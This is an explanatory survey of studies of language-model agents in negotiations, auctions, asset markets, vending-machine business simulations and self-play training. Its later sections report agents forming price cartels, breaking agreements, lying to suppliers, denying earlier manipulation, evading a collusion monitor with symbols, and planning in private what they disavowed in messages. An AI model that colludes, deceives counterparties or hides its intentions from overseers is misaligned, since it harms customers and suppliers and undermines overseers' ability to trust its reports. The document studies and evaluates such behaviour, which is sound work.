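*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations between a seller and a buyer. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit and the buyer resells it for $60, but only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low. They exchange messages and offers for up to ten rounds, trying to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Each agent's prompt includes both agents' discount factors.

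When each model bargained with a copy of itself, 98.9% of negotiations ended in a deal, and the deals captured 95.4% of the possible surplus before any discount for delay. The more patient side got more of the surplus, but for all nine models the split was closer to even than theory predicts. Buyers who were much more patient than the seller got 71%, compared with a prediction of about 91%, and buyers who were much less patient got 40%, compared with about 13%.

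Some older models also agreed to deals that lost money for one side, despite an instruction not to. GPT-4o mini did this in 36% of negotiations with a copy of itself, while the strongest model from each company never did.

### Do stronger models take more of the surplus?

Within one family of models, the stronger model seems to take more of the surplus. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini and tested each as both buyer and seller. The table gives the buyer's share.

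| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5-mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5-mini sells | 52.3% | 41.9% |

Sellers gain 7 to 14 percentage points by switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2, and buyers gain 3 to 10. The smallest gains could be due to chance, since similar comparisons in the paper have standard errors of about 2 points. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulated consumer purchases with older models, also found that larger models got better prices in both roles and that ability mattered more for sellers than for buyers.

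The results are harder to explain by model strength when the models come from different companies. The next table shows the buyer's share when the three companies' strongest models in the study bargained with each other and with themselves.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

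Liang and Xu emphasise that Qwen3-Max is the weakest seller, and it does give up at least two thirds of the surplus to every buyer. But it is also the most successful buyer against every seller. Qwen apparently ends up with low prices in either role, which hurts it only as a seller. Averaged over both roles, Gemini takes 56% of the surplus against GPT-5.2 and 59% against Qwen, and GPT-5.2 takes 54% against Qwen. These differences are much smaller than the table suggests at first sight.

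The researchers conclude that the company that made a model predicts who gets the surplus better than the model's capability does. Their evidence is limited, because they never paired a strong model from one company with a weak one from another. Also, when Qwen models bargain with copies of themselves, the buyer's share ranges from 53% to 91% depending on the model, which is as much as it varies between companies.

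Liang and Xu call patience the strongest influence on the split and attribute to it 90% of the variation their analysis explains. However, the analysis explains only 15% of the total variation and does not account for which company made the model. A firm that sets its agent's discount factor can expect to shift the average result, but individual deals will still vary widely.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) put stronger and weaker agents in a market for real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each received a $100 budget and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then advertised and bargained on Slack without further human involvement. In two of the four runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's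 smallest model. One of the all-Opus runs was binding, and the employees exchanged the goods from its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

Opus did better than Haiku as both seller and buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each, so their agents didn't give up sales to get better prices. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

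Anthropic acknowledges that the price effects may be overstated, because the agents chose which deals to make and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones. The company also reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. This comparison exaggerates Haiku's disadvantage as a buyer because it doesn't adjust for which items were bought. Replacing an Opus buyer with a Haiku buyer should account for about $2.45 of the $5.55 difference. The rest probably comes from different items or chance.

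Anthropic suggests that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 is fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of 28 people who were represented by Opus in one run and Haiku in another, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. The group was too small to show whether people could tell the difference.

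How people told their agents to bargain seemed to matter less than which model they had. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for higher prices, and after accounting for this the effect was not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. These results are hard to reconcile with *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), in which 253 people competed by writing prompts for agents that all used GPT-4o mini. In about 120,000 negotiations, agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but got less from each one, while more dominant agents got more per deal.

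Project Deal had only 69 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect of this kind. Newer models may also respond less to instructions about style. A discount factor, like the one in Liang and Xu's experiment, is a stronger instruction than "negotiate hard" because it changes what a deal is worth to the agent and is known to the other side.

### Why people find the competitive price

Unlike a buyer and a seller who bargain in private, traders in a continuous double auction have rivals. In this format, used by most large financial exchanges, many buyers and sellers make offers in the same market. Buyers' offers are called bids, and sellers' offers are called asks. A new bid must be higher than the best current bid, and a new ask must be lower than the best current ask. A trade takes place as soon as someone accepts the best offer from the other side.

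In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) used language models to repeat a famous market experiment by the economist Vernon Smith. Each of the 11 buyers has a private limit on the most it should pay, and each of the 11 sellers has one on the least it should accept. Both sets of limits run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents.

At a price of $2.00, six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade, so this is the competitive price. At $2.50, eight sellers want to trade but only four buyers do, and the four sellers without a buyer can do better by undercutting the others. At $1.50, more buyers than sellers want to trade, so buyers have a reason to outbid each other. Both pressures push the price towards $2.00, although no trader knows anyone else's limit.

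Traders also learn from earlier rounds. A seller who has just seen several goods sell for about $2.00 has little reason to accept $1.25 or hold out for $3.00. In Smith's 1962 experiment, the average price was $1.80 in the first round and $2.02 by the third.

### Language models in Smith's auction

Struski and colleagues ran ten sessions of five rounds with each of three models. In each round, a trader could buy or sell one unit. On each of up to 300 turns, the program picked a trader at random and let it make an offer. Every trader could see the full history of offers and trades. The table compares the first and last rounds. Dispersion is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00, so 3.5% means about 7 cents.

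| Traders | Average price | Dispersion | Possible gains realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith, 1962) | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8% → 3.5% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6% → 11.7% | 79% → 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7% → 28.1% | 83% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1% → 15.6% | 47% → 67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices steadily approached the competitive price, and even in its last round they were about as scattered as human traders' prices in their first. The larger GPT-5.4 missed the most gains from trade. Its traders usually improved on the best offer by a single cent and waited until the bid and the ask almost met. If these start $1 apart, closing the gap a cent at a time takes about 100 offers, so a round of 300 turns has room for about three trades. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades per round. Each trader was protecting its own share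 of a trade, which makes sense in zero-sum haggling, but together they lost a third or more of the possible gains in every round.

GPT-5.4 also made the opposite mistake. Once one side had made the first offer of a session, traders on the other side almost always opened at their own limits, offering to trade for no profit. They could have opened at a more profitable price and conceded later.

Gemini's traders accepted offers when the bid and ask were still about 50 cents apart on average. This let them complete more trades than GPT-5.4's traders, but it may also explain why their prices varied so much.

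Two of the study's choices complicate the comparison with people. The 300-turn limit penalises slow haggling, and Struski and colleagues accept that GPT-5.4 might trade more if rounds were longer. They also count fewer than six trades as a failure to reach equilibrium, but five are enough to realise all the gains from trade, because the sixth is between a buyer and a seller who both have limits of $2.00. Smith's traders made five trades in each of the first three rounds, so they may already have been fully efficient. Still, the difference in dispersion is large, and the sixth trade alone doesn't explain GPT-5.4's low trading volume.

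Surprisingly, the smallest model did best. When GPT-5.4 mini's buyers improved on the best bid, they raised it by more than 25 cents nearly 40% of the time, which kept the market active. The experiment wasn't designed to test model size, so this result could be specific to two particular models.

### What makes an auction competitive?

In Smith's market, the price falls when it is too high because some sellers can't find a buyer. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, built a market without this pressure. It has five sellers with costs of $80 and five buyers who value the good at $100, and each can trade one unit per round for 30 rounds. At any price between $80 and $100, all ten want to trade, so every seller can find a buyer. Supply and demand balance as well at $85 or $95 as at the midpoint, $90, which the researchers treat as the competitive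 price. The traders are therefore mostly bargaining over how to divide the $20 difference between the sellers' cost and the buyers' value.

A sixth seller would change this by making the competitive price $80, since at any higher price one seller would be unable to sell and could undercut the others. The balance between buyers and sellers can therefore matter more than the total number of traders. None of these auction experiments varied that balance, although adding sellers did reduce overpricing in the posted-price markets.

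Agrawal and colleagues varied whether sellers could message each other and whether they were under outside pressure. All traders in the table use GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. The last column gives the estimated number of trades, out of a maximum of 150, which is the sellers' total profit divided by their average profit per trade.

| Sellers' situation | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades, roughly |
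|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages, with pressure to keep margins high | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers who could talk asked for higher prices than those who couldn't, and their asks became more alike over time, so they may have been colluding. But they made about half as many trades and earned about a quarter less on average. The two groups' 95% intervals overlap for both price and profit, so the direction of these two differences is uncertain.

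Messages make explicit collusion easier to observe. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a report posted on an online forum, describes auctions in which three buyers and three sellers could chat privately. Without being told to, sellers proposed minimum prices and took turns making the best sale. OpenAI's o3 scored the logs and classified between 19% and 75% of games as showing strong signs of collusion, depending on which model was playing. These rates are weak evidence because they depend on another model's judgement and the report doesn't compare prices with and without the chat channel. Some of the quoted messages also show a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price, which is much closer to ordinary bargaining than to a cartel.

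Instructions had the clearest effect on price in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment. In the pressure condition, the prompt included a message from the seller's chief executive warning that management was tracking the average price of completed trades and would "decommission" agents that didn't keep healthy profit margins. The average price rose by almost $6. The researchers interpret this as more collusion, but a seller can meet this demand without coordinating with other sellers, by refusing to sell cheaply. That would also explain why so few trades took place.

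The overseer was a separate agent that read the sellers' messages. If it found clear collusion, the program limited every later message to five characters. Some sellers then sent symbols such as a downward arrow, apparently to suggest lower prices. Oversight lowered the average price to $86.24 when the sellers were under no other pressure, but had almost no effect when the chief executive demanded high margins. An overseer that reads messages can't do much about sellers who keep their prices high without coordinating.

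The choice of model made less difference. The average price was $91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, $88.63 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers and $89.37 with a mixture, and the intervals overlap.

None of these auction experiments varied the agents' memory, which could raise or lower prices. A record of past trades helped people find the competitive price in Smith's experiment. But in the posted-price markets, agents that saw the full history kept prices higher than agents that saw only summaries. Failure to converge on the competitive price can also look like collusion. Struski and colleagues point out that their traders sometimes paid above the competitive price even though they could not exchange messages, so a high price needs to be compared with what the same models do when they can't coordinate.

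### Bubbles in asset markets

People often buy an asset because they expect its price to rise, and their buying can make the expectation come true. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested whether language models produce bubbles in this way, using a market that economists had previously run with people. The asset pays an average dividend of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 3/0.05 = 60. Six agents forecast its price for 50 periods. If $\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1}$ is their average forecast for the next period, today's price is

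$$p_t = \frac{\bar{p}^{\,e}_{t+1} + 3}{1.05} .$$

The agents know the dividend and the interest rate but not this formula. They don't trade, and they earn more when their forecasts are closer to the actual price. The game is general-sum because all six can do well by making the same wrong forecast. If everyone keeps forecasting 80, the price is about 79 and each agent earns 98% of the maximum. If one agent sticks to the correct value of 60 while the others forecast 80, the price is about 76. That agent earns nothing, and the others still earn about 65% of the maximum.

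Saxena and colleagues define a bubble as a price that stays above 300, five times the asset's value of 60, for at least three periods. People produced bubbles in five of six markets. Of the 15 models that played against copies of themselves, o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced bubbles in every market, Qwen3-32B did in 40% of its markets, and the other ten never did. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 throughout, and GPT-5 Mini stayed very close to it.

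The researchers suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate a rising trend but don't work out what the asset is worth. In support of this, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers turned off its reasoning. The explanation fits o3 less well, because o3 was one of the strongest models in the study and produced a bubble every time.

When six different models traded together, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, even though only two of the six produced bubbles on their own. In some runs, the price was stable for the first 25 periods and then rose sharply.

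To see how stable models adapt, Saxena and colleagues placed either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, then switched to following the trend. Gemini earned 536 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini earned 320, less than the 406 its Qwen rivals averaged. According to its written explanations, Gemini predicted what the others would forecast and adjusted its own forecast to match, whereas GPT-5 Mini moved more gradually from the asset's value to the trend. Gemini also made the market more volatile, while GPT-5 Mini made it less volatile.

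The paper describes this adaptation as exploiting less sophisticated agents, which seems too strong for this experiment because Gemini was rewarded for accuracy and took nothing directly from the Qwen agents. In a market with real trades, it could use the same skill to buy early in a bubble and sell before the crash, and the agents who bought from it near the top would lose money.

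## What do they do when each runs a business beside its rivals?

A shopkeeper has far more room to cooperate and to cheat than a trader in one of those auctions, because besides setting prices, a shopkeeper has to find suppliers, keep the shelves full, answer complaints and compete with the same rivals for months. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, simulates this kind of business in *Vending-Bench 2*. A language model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine.

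The agent searches for wholesalers, orders from them by email, moves the goods from storage to the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or change the terms, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The site costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The prompt includes a warning that the agent will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end.

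Vending-Bench Arena puts several of these agents at the same location, each with its own machine. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, they can email each other, trade goods and send payments. Each agent's score is still its own final balance, so the game is general-sum. The agents can discuss keeping their prices up, which the sellers in the main pricing experiments could not do. Unlike Werewolf, the game doesn't make lying part of its rules, so a lie here is better evidence of a model's inclinations.

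### The price floor of July 2026

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ran vending machines on a busy tourist street. They knew their rivals were AI agents but saw only human pseudonyms. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell a bottled drink for less than $2.15. A bottle cost $1.50 wholesale, so each sale at $2.15 would earn 65 cents.

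As soon as the others had agreed, Sol broke the agreement by setting its own price at $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the simulation's management and demanded that it intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it.

A simplified market shows why one cent matters so much. Suppose 300 buyers come each day, each buys one bottle at the lowest price, and they split evenly between machines that tie. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that customers in the arena almost always pick the cheapest option, so demand there is probably similar. The table gives each agent's daily profit.

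| Prices of Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3 | Sol | Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.15, $2.15, $2.15 | $65 | $65 | $65 | $195 |
| $2.14, $2.15, $2.15 | $192 | $0 | $0 | $192 |
| $2.14, $2.14, $2.15 | $96 | $96 | $0 | $192 |
| $2.14, $2.14, $2.14 | $64 | $64 | $64 | $192 |
| $1.51, $1.51, $1.51 | $1 | $1 | $1 | $3 |

By undercutting its rivals, Sol earns a cent less on each bottle but sells three times as many, so its profit that day nearly triples, from $65 to $192. The sellers' combined profit hardly changes, so nearly all of Sol's gain comes from its rivals, which makes the contest almost zero-sum on that day.

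Matching the cut, as Opus 5 did, is a weak punishment. Sol has already gained $127, and once all three machines charge $2.14, it earns only $1 a day less than under the agreement. An agent that expects its rivals only to match should break every agreement it makes. Opus 5 could have earned $189 by charging $2.13 instead, and Sol could then have charged $2.12. Cutting by another cent remains profitable until the price reaches $1.51, where everyone earns $1 a day. At that price, Sol would lose its first-day gain in two days, so the threat of a price war can hold a cartel together.

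Perfectly calculating sellers who all knew this about each other would never start a cartel in a game with a fixed end after one year. On the last day, no rival has time to retaliate, so each seller should undercut the others. If they all expect that, none has a reason to keep its price up the day before, and the same argument works back to the first day. The models repeatedly formed cartels, so they either didn't reason this far ahead or didn't expect their rivals to.

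### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending machine beside Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. It persuaded all three to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to Claude World, a site that summarised Andon's results. An email quoted by the business magazine Inc. suggests how it recruited them. In the email, Claude Opus 4.6 told one rival that "Owen Johnson", the pseudonym of GPT-5.2, was already coordinating with it.

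Opus 4.6 also worked against the other members of its cartel. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that it steered rivals to expensive suppliers, denied this several simulated months later, and sold chocolate bars at a considerable markup to rivals that were desperate for stock. Rivals with higher costs have less room to cut prices, and Opus 4.6 also profits from the resale.

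Claude Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs tested in May, still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and Andon found none of the deception it had seen in them. After one agreement it raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When a rival went below an agreed price, Opus 4.8 threatened a price war and pointed out that it and another cartel member had much larger reserves. The GPT-4 agents in the pricing experiments hardly responded to undercutting, so this is much clearer evidence that a language model will threaten retaliation to keep prices high.

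In five arena games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed cartels, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Opus 4.8 accepted some of the invitations, while GPT-5.5 accepted none. Refusing doesn't seem to be a fixed trait of GPT-5.5, because it had joined cartels in an earlier contest with Opus 4.7.

In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing in its written reasoning as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". NeuronFeed describes another case, in which Fable 5 told a rival that it would not enter any agreement to fix prices while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Matching is ordinary competition when it brings a price down, but it can have the same effect as a cartel when it keeps a price up. An overseer who read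 only the emails would see Fable 5 refuse to fix prices and would not know about its plan to match them.

Five games are too few to compare models, so Andon ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally prone to collude, a gap at least this wide would occur about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of all its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

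In July, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games, and sometimes agreed to a minimum price while already planning to undercut it on the most profitable items. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3. These counts probably exaggerate the difference in trustworthiness, because an agent that makes more agreements has more to break. Inc. Russia does not give the total number of agreements each agent made with these counts.

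Opus 5 also set itself up as a wholesaler. It offered rivals discounts only if they charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war if they refused. This is a cartel that is easier to enforce than an ordinary one, because a supplier can punish a rival by withdrawing a discount instead of lowering its own retail prices. Fable 5 similarly planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock.

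### September 2026: no cartels, but lies to suppliers

The pattern changed with the next set of models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four arena games among these three models. None of them colluded, and GPT-6 Sol won three of the games.

| Model | Average arena balance | Average balance alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $10,530 | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,094 | $9,235 |
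| Grok 4.7 | $7,930 | $10,537 |

Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The absence of cartels is weaker evidence of restraint by GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7, because one reliable refuser may be enough to make a cartel pointless. When buyers go to the cheapest machine, a single seller that stays out of the cartel can take all the customers. Testing GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 against a model that keeps proposing cartels, as Opus 5 did, would reveal more about their restraint.

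All three models deceived suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could read when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose. This standard is much stricter than counting suspicious phrases, and it probably misses some lies.

In one run, Opus 5.5 lowered the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that these were what its previous distributor had charged. It reported $0.95 for a can of Coke that had cost about $1.20. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. In another run, it paid $1.35 for a soda and then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and been refused. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

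Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to match a price of $2.45 when the real price was $2.55, then told another supplier that the first was charging $2.45. Its notes included a policy of not telling suppliers when they had mistakenly sent the same goods twice. GPT-6 Sol is the first GPT model that Andon has caught lying to a supplier. It also kept goods it had never paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

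The examples involving Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 come from solo runs, so the models lied without pressure from a rival. That makes sense, because haggling with a supplier over the price of a can is zero-sum with or without a competitor, so the incentive to lie is the same.

### Did misconduct pay?

Some individual lies clearly saved the agents money. Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone. It was buying from others too and placed only one more order. According to Claude World, the lie got it a 40% discount. Opus 5.5's invented soda price saved it 35 cents a can.

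The final balances are much less clear. The next table lists models by their average balance when running a machine alone and shows whether Andon found that they lied to suppliers.

| Model | Average balance alone | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | none found |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | yes |
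| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | none found |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | none found |

The three models with no known lies average about $10,900 and the six others about $10,700, so there is no sign that lying decides the ranking. Adding Claude Opus 4.8, which behaved better than its predecessors and earned much less, would lower the first group's average. But Opus 4.8 also made business mistakes that honesty doesn't require. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and often left its machine mostly empty.

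Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites Andon's estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year, four times the balance of even GPT-6 Astra. Models could still earn much more through ordinary business skill, so differences in skill could easily hide whatever a model earns by lying.

The arena results don't show that misconduct helps either. Fable 5 proposed every cartel in its five games and finished last. In July, according to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Opus 5 broke the most agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. (Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) has Opus 5 finishing first with $11,182, but that was its average from running a machine alone.)

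The three agents in July averaged about $5,900 despite the cartels among them, while the three in September, which did not collude, averaged about $8,900. Opus 5 also earned 37% less in the arena than alone, a bigger drop than for GPT-5.6 Sol or any of the September models. A successful cartel should make its members richer as a group, but the July cartels may have broken down too quickly to help anyone, as the price floor did. The September models may also be better at the job, so we can't tell from these averages what a lasting cartel would be worth.

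A fairer test would compare the same model's balance with and without a rule against lying and collusion, in otherwise identical games. The difference would measure how much the model earns from misconduct, because its general ability would be the same in both.

### What developers have done with the results

Anthropic has treated these tests as evidence about behaviour as well as ability. *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, reports both a record Vending-Bench score and a greater tendency to pursue winning at any cost, which led to price collusion, deception and false claims. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, cites Andon's findings on Opus 4.6 as part of the evidence for its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

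The system card for Opus 4.8 listed a lack of robustness against adversarial agents among the model's weaknesses, according to a post on X that Backlist collected. This is consistent with the money Opus 4.8 lost to fraudulent suppliers and helps explain its poor result. For Fable 5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) first gave maximum effort as the model's best setting on Vending-Bench, but the company corrected this to high effort two days later, which shows that a single score needs careful reading.

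The results for Opus 5 look harder to reconcile with Anthropic's account. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had announced days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be true, because a rate averaged over many kinds of test can fall while a model still lies often in one setting, especially a year-long contest for money. A customer who plans to use Opus 5 as a purchasing agent should probably give more weight to the vending-machine results than to the average rate.

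### A few games, and a prompt about money

Most of these findings rest on four to six games. If three equally good models played four games, there would be about a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three, so GPT-6 Sol's three wins prove little by themselves. Its average lead of more than $2,400 and its strong solo results are stronger evidence that it is the better player. Andon Labs itself warned against reading too much into one evaluation, and it ran the 24 extra simulations because five games were not enough.

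Small samples are a bigger problem for ranking models than for showing that a behaviour is possible. One cartel is enough to show that Opus 4.6 can organise one, but not how often it would do so or whether it is worse than another model.

The prompt is a more serious difficulty because it told the model to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance" (Manthorpe 2026, *Claude Opus 4.6*). A model could reasonably take this as permission to bluff, and human buyers also bluff about competing offers. On this view, the test measures how readily a model obeys a ruthless employer.

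Andon's best answer to the claim that the prompt alone caused the lies is a comparison between models. According to Andon Labs, GPT-5.5 quoted real prices to suppliers and GPT-6 Astra never lied, so the aim of making money doesn't force a model to deceive. The comparison doesn't show that Opus 5 or Grok 4.7 would lie under a more ordinary instruction, such as to run the business profitably and within the law. That matters in practice because a company that deploys an agent can choose how to word its instructions.

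Misconduct also carries little risk in the simulation. Management accepts complaints but never acted on one in the July games, so Sol's demand for a fine had no effect. The possibility of punishment does seem to influence some models. Before joining one cartel, Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it, noted that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and went ahead. In another case, it turned down a proposal as risky and "probably against the rules". Andon Labs contrasts this with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude on the grounds that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. Fines might therefore deter Opus 4.8 quite easily, but a model that behaves well only to avoid them is a poor choice for work that nobody monitors.

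### Did the agents know that it was a simulation?

Several of the models recognized, at least some of the time, that they were in a simulation. Manthorpe reports that Opus 4.6 did, and Opus 4.8 referred to what "this sim" allows. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip refunding a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway", which suggests that this knowledge sometimes affected its decisions. If no customer exists, keeping the refund hurts nobody, so the model's choice is weak evidence of how it would treat a real customer.

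But knowing that it is in a simulation can also make a model behave better. When Opus 4.8 wondered what punishments the simulation might contain, it sometimes became more cautious. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested might hide habits it would show in real work. So it is unclear whether these runs overstate or understate real misconduct, and the answer may differ between models.

Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson doesn't deny that the models knew they were in a simulation. According to Inc. Russia, he replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has yet shown that current models can. This is a good reason not to dismiss the results, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour carries over to real businesses, since a model that confuses the two might also bring its good habits from real work into the simulation.

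In Andon Labs' later project, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Early results mostly show that making a profit is hard. One business, Santa Picked Up, made four sales and lost $177, and another, Same Day Funeral Programs, made two and lost $503. The agents compete for rank but sell different things, so they have little reason to fix prices with each other. To test whether the cartels carry over to real markets, two or more agents would have to sell similar goods to the same real customers, with someone ready to refund the buyers if prices went up.

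## What does training a model to beat opponents change?

The vending-machine agents competed for a simulated year without any change to their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model responds. Training a model on the results of contests does change its weights, so whatever it learns carries over to its later work. Researchers hope it will learn to reason better, but it could also develop a habit of doing whatever wins.

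### How a model learns by playing itself

In self-play, a model learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses three two-player zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation over resources. One model plays both seats, and the prompt includes the seat it is playing. On each turn, the model writes its reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, the winning seat gets +1 and the losing seat −1, or both get 0 for a draw. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text the model wrote as the winner slightly more likely and the text it wrote as the loser slightly less likely.

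In simplified form, the update after one game is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{p \in \{0,1\}} \; \sum_{t \in T_p} (R_p - b_p)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p) .$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the model's weights, $R_p$ is the result for seat $p$, and $T_p$ is the set of turns on which that seat moved. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p)$ is the probability that the model writes the text $y_t$ in game state $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely, and $\eta$ is the step size. The baseline $b_p$ is a running average of the seat's results, which the program updates after each game by $b_p \leftarrow 0.95\,b_p + 0.05\,R_p$.

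Each seat needs its own baseline because most games favour one side. If the first player at tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%, its average result is +0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. A single baseline for both seats would be 0, so the model would get credit for moving first. With separate baselines, a draw counts as −0.4 for the first player, who did worse than usual, and +0.4 for the second, who did better than usual.

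Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *GAMESMITH* that a shared baseline, like any baseline that doesn't depend on the player's moves, affects how noisy the weight updates are but not their average. But in SPIRAL, the noise was enough to ruin the training. Without separate baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it answered with little more than the word "bet", and its score on mathematics problems fell from 35% to 12%. With separate baselines, it kept reasoning and its scores rose.

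### Improving, or going round in circles?

Self-play is attractive because the game's rules determine who won, so nobody has to write problems or mark answers. The opponent also improves along with the learner, which keeps the games from becoming too easy.

A model can keep beating its previous version without getting better. A model that mostly plays rock can learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and each version beats the one before. Training against a mixture of old versions makes this cycling harder, because a new strategy has to do well against all of them.

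Liu and colleagues report that their model won between 50% and 52% of games against the version of itself from 16 training steps earlier. By contrast, a model they trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite raised its win rate against that opponent from 0% to 62.5%, and they conclude that it was exploiting the opponent rather than continuing to learn. But real improvement would also raise the win rate against a fixed opponent, and a model that was cycling through strategies could still win about half its games against a recent copy of itself.

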